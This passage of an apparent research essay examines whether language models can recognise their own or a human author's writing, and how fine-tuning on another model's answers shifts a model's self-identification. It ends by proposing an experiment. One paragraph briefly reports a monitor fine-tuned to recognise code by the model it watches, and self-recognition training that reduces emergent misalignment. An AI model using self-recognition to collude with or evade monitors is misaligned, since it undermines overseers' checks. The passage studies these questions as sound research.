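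Some readers relied on single clues, as we would expect from the earlier argument about habits. Claude's version of the first article used the word "unhinged", which Hanania says he would never use. His own version included an aside that some of the candidate's remarks didn't bother him, which he thought identified him as the author.

However, the readers may not have been recognising Hanania's style. Regular readers did no better than people who hardly knew his work, which is odd if they were comparing the articles with a style they remembered. They could have succeeded by spotting the two AI texts and choosing the remaining one. In that case, the survey shows that the imitations still sounded like AI, but it shows little about how well Claude imitated his style.

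The respondents were also volunteers, and naming an author in a prompt is one of the weakest ways to get an imitation. A fairer comparison would be to give Claude Hanania's articles first, or fine-tune a model on them, and then ask readers to choose between imitations of him and of a similar columnist.

### Can a model recognise its own writing?

The Bayes argument should apply best to a model's own output, because the model's probabilities are the exact distribution that the text came from. If recognition came with the ability to write, models should be especially good at recognising their own text.

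Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested this with computer code. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved problems from three collections of Python exercises. Each model then saw one solution at a time and answered whether it had written it. Only a third of the solutions were its own, so a model that always answered no would be right 67% of the time. To correct for this, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

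BA = ½ [P(yes | own solution) + P(no | someone else's)]

Any model that ignores the code scores 50%, however often it claims authorship. The five models scored between 49% and 58% on every collection.

The models seemed to do better when they had to choose between their own solution and another model's. GPT-5 picked its own over Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time. But always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. Across the pairs, accuracy closely followed how often a model's own solution was the longer one (correlation 0.93). DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest solutions of the four models with full results, picked its own only about 30% of the time.

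Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, explanatory notes and type labels from the code, standardised its layout and renamed local variables. When they retested twelve results, ten fell to around chance, and the other two tracked a remaining difference in length. A classifier trained on the same code could still tell most pairs of models apart, so the code still contained evidence of authorship, but the models didn't use it when asked.

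In another task, the researchers gave a judge model two solutions and the names of their two authors, and asked which author wrote which. For two of the pairs, every judge did worse than chance. The judges could tell the styles apart but swapped the names.

Four of the five models were small, fast or fairly old, and all had to answer in a single token, although some could reason first. Short programs also leave less room for style than essays do. Earlier studies of prose disagree. Barkhordar and Thapa cite a 2024 result by Panickssery and colleagues in which GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. They also cite Davidson and colleagues, who found no consistent self-recognition in ten models and thought the models were choosing whichever answer they considered best.

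Models can learn to recognise their own work, though. Barkhordar and Thapa describe a monitoring model that its developers fine-tuned to recognise code by the model it was monitoring, and it remained effective after they removed the comments from the code. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on self-recognition can reduce emergent misalignment, and that the fine-tuning which causes the misalignment lowers self-recognition to about 50%. That drop needs to be checked against changes in answer length, because a pairwise score can fall to chance just because a model starts writing longer or shorter answers.

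In the laboratory test by Desai and colleagues, Fable was no better at recognising Claude's prose than at recognising the prose of Claude's competitors. This suggests that it learned the laboratories' styles by reading examples of them, and that being a Claude model gave it no advantage.

### Writing like Claude and claiming to be Claude

Fine-tuning can change what a model calls itself even when no model is named in the training data. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known models and dropped any answers that mentioned a model or laboratory. He fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them who they were. As a control, he trained the same models on answers written by people.

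OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its replies after training on human answers, and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised its claims to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%, but training on answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect. Zhong's explanation, which is close to the persona selection model, is that pretraining data now contains many conversations with AI assistants, so a model learns what Claude's answers look like and that their writer is called Claude.

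Most of the effect seems to come from style. When Zhong had Sonnet's answers rewritten in broken "caveman" English without formatting, the effect nearly disappeared in two of three models, while the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 percentage points. The new identity was also shallow in the one case he examined. A Qwen model that claimed to be Claude 40% of the time after training still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude hedged. Each of Zhong's experiments used a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

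In August 2026, other researchers tried to separate the model that writes an answer from the model the answer sounds like. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, either by name or from three anonymous examples, and removed explicit references to identity. They then fine-tuned three student models on each combination of writer, imitated model and method, for 36 runs in total. For comparison, they also trained the students on the writers' ordinary answers and on human answers, using the same 1,000 questions in the same order.

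They measured style with a classifier that identified which of the three models had written an ordinary answer 82% of the time. Averaged over all the runs, the changes in percentage points were:

| Measure | Change towards the imitated model |
|---|---|
| Style of the imitations used for training | +13.71 |
| Style of the students' own writing | +10.64 |
| Students' claims to be the imitated model | +0.28 |

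The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. The students still claimed to be the model that had actually written the answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. A student could therefore write more like Gemini and still identify itself as Claude.

One explanation is that the true writer leaves a subtler trace that the imitation doesn't remove. But the imitations were also incomplete, since in 35 of the 36 runs the classifier still scored the student's writing highest for the true writer. A student that could recognise the dominant style in its training data would then name the true writer too, so the result doesn't show that style and identity are separate. Students whose style moved further didn't claim the new identity more often, which is stronger evidence for a separation.

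DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception again. Its claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points when Gemini imitated Claude by name, and by 15.9 points when Gemini worked from examples. Yet Gemini's writing moved further towards Claude with the examples. Something other than the measured style must have affected DeepSeek's claims, perhaps the kind of advice or reasoning in the answers.

The researchers ran most conditions only once. They repeated the condition with the strongest imitation, in which Gemini wrote as GPT, and got the same split between style and claims.

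Neither experiment tested whether a student could recognise an author, because asking a model who made it doesn't involve showing it a text. Whether a student calls itself Claude or Qwen doesn't establish whether it can pick out Claude's answers from others. The experiments show that a model can link a style to a name, but the name it uses for itself also depends on how its developers trained it to answer questions about who made it.

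### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these studies controlled which direction the models learned. Researchers could do so with about thirty writers whose work was absent from pretraining, perhaps people who contribute private writing, as the peer reviewers did. They would give each writer an invented name and fine-tune separate copies of one model on the same pages:

| Training | If it is one ability | If the abilities are separate |
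|---|---|---|
| Predict the page from the name | The model can also name the author of a new page | It can imitate but not name |
| Predict only the name from the page | The model can also write in each style on request | It can name but not imitate |

The test pages should be new and cover subjects that all thirty writers have written about. People who know the writers' work should judge the imitations, along with an attribution model not used in the training. Copies of the model trained with the names shuffled would show how much of the result comes from training on the pages alone.

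The researchers should also take the copy that learned to predict pages from names and measure its loss on each new page after each of the thirty names. If the right name gives the lowest loss but the model does no better than chance when asked who wrote the page, its weights contain enough information to identify the author by Bayes' rule, but the model can't use it to answer the question. If the right name doesn't give the lowest loss either, the model never learned the styles well enough for the test to be valid.

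The reversal experiments suggest that this copy would write in the right styles but be unable to name the writers. If it could name them without being trained to, that would be the best evidence so far that imitation and recognition are one ability.
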